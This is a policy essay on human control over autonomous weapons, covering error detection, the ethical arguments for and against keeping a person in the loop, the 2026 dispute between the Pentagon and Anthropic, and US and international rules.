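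As with the battery's infrared check, a second checker helps most when it makes different errors from the first. But to catch the machine's error, the operator has to look at the bus itself, and people tend to accept a machine's label without enough checking. People also add errors of their own, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The ostriches and turtles show that people and machines make different errors, but they don't show that the two together make fewer.

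Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that, by default, people keep a high level of control over choosing and attacking targets, unless states agree that a specific weapon, used in a specific way, is acceptable with less. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to reduce human control. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets would be obvious candidates for an exception, since diplomats have not challenged their autonomy.

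The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and on those that target people. It would allow others if there were limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and how many attacks they make, and if a person could supervise them and switch them off. Several of these limits would cap the number of vans attacked in the example even if the supervisor noticed nothing.

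### If the weapon works better alone

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They feel no fear or anger, and they may aim more precisely. They also don't need to protect themselves, so designers can program them to hold fire when in doubt. He cited an official 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

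Arkin's point about self-protection is the most useful one here. A frightened soldier may not think it safe to hold fire, but if a ground robot holds fire, at most the robot is lost. This advantage disappears when the machine protects people, as the battery does. Arkin also admitted that making machines distinguish targets better than soldiers do was a daunting problem, and he did not assume anyone would solve it.

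Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that if a weapon works better without a person, it is very hard to justify keeping one for the sake of safety. That seems right. If an air-defense battery's crew blocked so many real interceptions that more people died overall, it would be a mistake to call the crew a safeguard. But her conclusion depends on knowing that the weapon will work better alone in the conditions of the next war, not just that it did so on average in past tests.

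She also argues that human control can be an illusion even when there is plenty of time. Her example is a targeting system whose test operators keep distrusting correct labels, perhaps because something near the target looks like a school bus. Engineers remove the misleading detail from the display, the operators agree with the machine more often, and the test scores improve. But the engineers have also trained the operators to accept the machine's judgement. When there really is a school bus, the display may no longer show the detail that would have made an operator hesitate.

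A tester can check for this by planting new errors after engineers finish adjusting the display. If the operators catch fewer than before, the adjustments have weakened the human check while making the system look better.

Davidovic's last argument is that choosing one target on good evidence is morally no different from describing a group of targets on equally good evidence and letting the weapon find them within a set area. There is often a practical difference, though, because the description gets older while the weapon searches. Tan gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for individual tanks in the area, it isn't clear that they are still attacking the group the commander chose. The evidence that was good enough at launch may no longer be good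 enough, and Davidovic would presumably accept this as a reason to ask the commander again.

Missy Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control, although she had observed that nobody knew how to certify such weapons as better than people. On this view, the important human decision comes earlier, when testers establish whether the weapon is good enough. This fits the fastest weapons, whose operators can do little more than press a button. But certification has the same limits as the testing behind it, so an army that relies on it still needs people to watch for mistakes once the weapon is in use.

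Much of this disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is missing. Davidovic and Cummings would decide based on performance, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person until someone has made the case for an exception. Requiring a person by default seems reasonable where pausing does little harm, but where a pause could lead to a ship being sunk, keeping a person in the loop also needs evidence to support it.

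### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, an argument about reliability became a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

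Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. His objection depends on error rates, so it could stop applying if the systems improve. But he did not say what error rate would be low enough or how to measure it.

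The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

Parnell's reply is about who should decide. It leaves reliability open, since a use can be lawful and still unreliable. The Pentagon can change its own rules on autonomous weapons without asking Congress, because they are policy. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

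The Pentagon has a serious point about dependence on a supplier. If a company switched off a model during an operation, every unit using it would lose it at once, which is a common-cause failure. A company also has its own reputation to protect, and voters did not elect it. But the company that built a model may know about faults the military hasn't found.

The White House sided with the Pentagon on control in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that many people see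 this as a response to the dispute. The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, so Amodei's question about evidence remains.

### Responsibility and dignity

Imagining a weapon that never attacks the wrong target can show whether an argument for human control depends on error rates. Scharre's and Anthropic's arguments would lose their force. Many people would still object to the weapon, usually because they think someone must answer for a killing or that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

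The argument about responsibility is that if software chooses the target and the attack is unlawful, there may be nobody to blame. The programmer did not foresee the attack, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want a person to be an "accountability attractor" as well as a fail-safe actor.

The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a commander can be responsible for where they use the weapon, and is to blame for the result if they send it somewhere without good reason to think it will attack only lawful targets. Johannes Himmelreich adds that control over a probable outcome can be enough for responsibility. An artillery officer doesn't know exactly where each shell will land, but they know roughly how widely shells scatter, so they can be blamed for firing too close to a hospital.

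The comparison works only if the commander knows the weapon's error rate in the place where they intend to use it. That rate is part of what a commander has to know before anyone can fairly hold them responsible. The argument requires a person who understands the weapon and can refuse to use it, but that person doesn't have to approve each shot.

Concern for accountability can even count against a last-second human check. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. This could easily happen to an operator with 5.5 seconds to stop the battery. An inquiry might blame the operator and overlook the people who chose the software and the staffing.

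People who object on grounds of dignity argue that no one should die because a machine matched them to a pattern. They think the decision should be made by someone who can understand what a death means and can show mercy. A lower error rate does not answer this objection, which also applies to lawful killings.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, disputes this argument in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and acts on his conclusions. Decades of psychological research suggest that real soldiers in combat are often frightened, biased or angry, and that many kill without the reflection that critics expect. If dignity requires the killer to weigh the victim's life, much of ordinary warfare violates it, such as when an artillery crew fires at coordinates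 without ever seeing the people there.

Heller's criticism is strong against anyone who says that human killing respects dignity and machine killing doesn't. A defender of that view could make the narrower claim that a soldier is at least able to show mercy, while a machine isn't, and that we blame soldiers who don't even try. Heller's evidence doesn't refute this, since people can have a capacity they often fail to use. But the narrower claim does little to justify relying on a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name. If the reason for having a person is that they can show mercy, they need enough time and information to do so.

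The dignity argument concerns attacks on people, so it doesn't support a rule against software that shoots down an unmanned missile.

### Five questions about a weapon

The arguments that depend on error rates turn on five facts about the weapon and its use.

| Question | Reason for a person to approve each attack | Reason to set limits in advance instead |
|---|---|---|
| How much time is there? | Enough to check the evidence | Only enough to press a button |
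| Is there a safe state? | Waiting or breaking off does little harm | Waiting may kill the people the weapon protects |
| Does the person have separate information? | They have it and use it | They see only the machine's display |
| How much harm can one error do? | Many deaths, or a wider war | Little, or damage that someone can repair |
| How many weapons share the flaw? | Many, and they could repeat it quickly | Few, or something else stops the series |

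A person can catch an error only with enough time and a separate source of information. How much it matters to catch the error depends on the harm one error does and the number of weapons, while the safe state determines how much harm a mistaken "stop" does. Even if a person has no realistic chance of catching a terrible error, that doesn't justify leaving the decision to the machine. The army may have to redesign the weapon or not use it there.

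Here is how four weapons or decisions compare.

| | Ship missile defence | Loitering munition over a town | Target list | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds to about a minute | Minutes while circling, seconds in the dive | Hours or days | Minutes |
| Safe state | Uncertain, since holding fire may lose the ship | Break off, or crash on empty ground | Leave the target alone | Don't launch |
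| Separate information | Sometimes, but rarely in time | Some, while the radio link works | Yes, if reviewers look for it | Yes, from other sensors and from politics |
| Harm from one error | An airliner full of passengers | A bus or a family home | A school full of children | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Sharing the flaw | Ships with the same software | Every munition of that type | Every target from the same database | Every command post that gets the same warning |
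| Main job for a person | Set the firing conditions and check slower tracks | Approve each target | Check the evidence for each target | Decide whether to launch |

A fast missile flying close to the sea may leave a ship's crew about five seconds to decide how to respond, and a slower one nearly fifty, so a single rule would not suit both. Davidovic describes how the commander of the Aegis system instead chooses in advance among four levels of autonomy for different kinds of threat. The system might fire by itself at some threats and wait for approval on others. It can follow and engage more than 100 targets at once, too many for a crew to review individually.

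The human decision about the fast missiles therefore comes when the commander sets the conditions for automatic fire. For slower tracks, the crew should approve each shot. The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* show that this approval is worth little if the crew no longer knows what is around the ship. The dignity argument applies only if the target has people aboard.

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars and attack one without further orders. A military radar signal is fairly good evidence of a military target over open sea. But a loitering munition used over a town may be looking for vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and a family may walk past the target after the operator has launched it.

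This case has most of the features that favour having a person approve each target. The munition can usually wait or break off, the operator has minutes to decide while it circles, and a flaw could affect hundreds of identical munitions. Software should therefore break off the attack if the link fails before the operator approves a target, although this lets an enemy stop attacks by jamming the link. An army might accept a different rule in an area it had good reason to believe was empty of civilians, with a short time limit in case civilians arrived.

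Some armies may already have accepted that rule in places with civilians. Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets with no operator. But *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, says nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself, and that Russia has come closest. The paper later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which shows that even specialists use "fully autonomous" loosely.

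People reviewing a target list often have hours to do it, and delaying a strike on a building by a day usually does little harm. They can also get separate information, such as a recent satellite image or a telephone call to someone who knows the town. These are all reasons for a person to check every target. Another is that one out-of-date database can supply hundreds of wrong entries, as the strike on the school in Minab suggests.

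Human review has to be a real check. Commanders who approve more targets than their reviewers can properly examine should at least stop calling the approvals of the other targets a safeguard.

Testing can't show that an automatic nuclear launch system is safe enough. Showing that it would launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of operation without a false launch, according to the rule of three. Nobody can establish such a rate for people either, and the three false warnings that officers caught don't provide one.

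The other facts in the table support having a person in the decision. Not launching is safe for a country whose submarines would survive a first strike, since it can still retaliate later. Officers can compare a warning with data from other sensors and consider whether an attack makes political sense. A person who can only refuse can't cause a launch that the machine would not have started, but can delay a genuine order, which matters more to a country that fears losing all its weapons in a first strike.

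### The American rules

The Pentagon's policy is still its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person in the loop. According to Tan, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the quoted phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

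A Department of Defense directive requires weapons to work against enemies who adapt. If a weapon can't keep an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or request the operator's input. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment and data, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive also adopts the principle that military AI should be able to detect unintended consequences and that people should be able to switch it off.

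The directive calls for both detection and recovery but doesn't specify how much of either is enough. Its most concrete recovery rule applies when a weapon breaches its limits on time or area, so it doesn't cover a munition that attacks the wrong target, such as a school bus, within those limits. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review.

The directive covers only weapons, so it seems to leave out software that just recommends targets. CSIS thinks this is a mistake, because the important choice increasingly happens in the software that selects targets and directs the drones. It wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. But that definition might still exclude a program like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve. A rule would have to apply to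 recommendations as well to cover the error in Minab.

The June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. No revision appears to have become public by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo that sets dates for a new command to run the military's drone efforts, including the start of operations by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is therefore planning the organisation that will use these weapons while the published rules for them are overdue for revision.

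The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This is very close to what engineers call detection and recovery. In the revised directive, defining controllability in terms testers can measure will matter more than keeping the phrase about human judgement.

Congress may write its own rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the draft would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, to give operators adequate monitoring data, and to record how they selected targets. Another provision would set up a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The collection could be very useful, since accident reports leave out errors that somebody caught.

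The bill also uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which Senator Mark Kelly had promoted (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A separate section would have the Pentagon study whether using AI makes troops lose essential skills. The office that would check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a two-thirds cut in the Pentagon's budget request, so the rules could become stricter while testing gets weaker.

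None of this was law when the two chambers began combining their bills. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported in November that negotiators were still working on the final text. Democrats won both chambers that month, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed as next in line to chair the committee from January. Reed co-wrote the bill on which the Senate language is based. If these provisions drop out of this year's bill, they may well return in the next one.

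### The international rules

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In a 2023 report, the treaty's group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Drafts from 2025 added "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and mentioned mechanisms that could let a weapon deactivate itself. In September 2026 the experts agreed on a set of elements for an international instrument.

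At their Seventh Review Conference in November, the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop the instrument but did not decide whether it should be legally binding. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate one immediately. The month before, 163 states had supported such a mandate in a UN General Assembly committee.

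If the eventual instrument keeps the limits on time, area and scale, it will reduce how often one flaw can repeat. Self-deactivation would add a way to recover from errors. Neither provision would require anyone to measure whether an operator or a machine can recognise a wrong target.

A separate political commitment covers nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement provides no way to check compliance and covers only the decision itself, so a president who acted on a false warning produced by AI would still be in control in this sense. The Senate bill would likewise ban autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

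| Text | Status | Detecting errors | Recovering from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy since 2023, revision overdue | Required in general terms | End the attack or ask the operator if limits fail |
| June 2026 memorandum | Presidential order | Monitoring required | Corrective action required |
| Senate defence bill | Committee draft, June 2026 | Supervision, monitoring data and incident records | Termination and manual control |
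| UN experts' drafts, to 2025 | Background to the two-year mandate | No clear requirement | Limits on time, area and scale, and self-deactivation |
| Review Conference mandate | Talks over the next two years | None yet | None yet |
| US–China statement | Political commitment, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An army could comply with every text in this table without knowing what share of wrong targets its operators catch, or how many they catch in time. A rule could require armies to measure both, along with the false-alarm rate, in a test with planted errors, and to test again whenever the software, the display or the enemy's methods change substantially. The directive already requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon after substantial changes to its algorithms or the expected countermeasures, so the Pentagon would be extending an existing procedure to the people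 who supervise the weapon.
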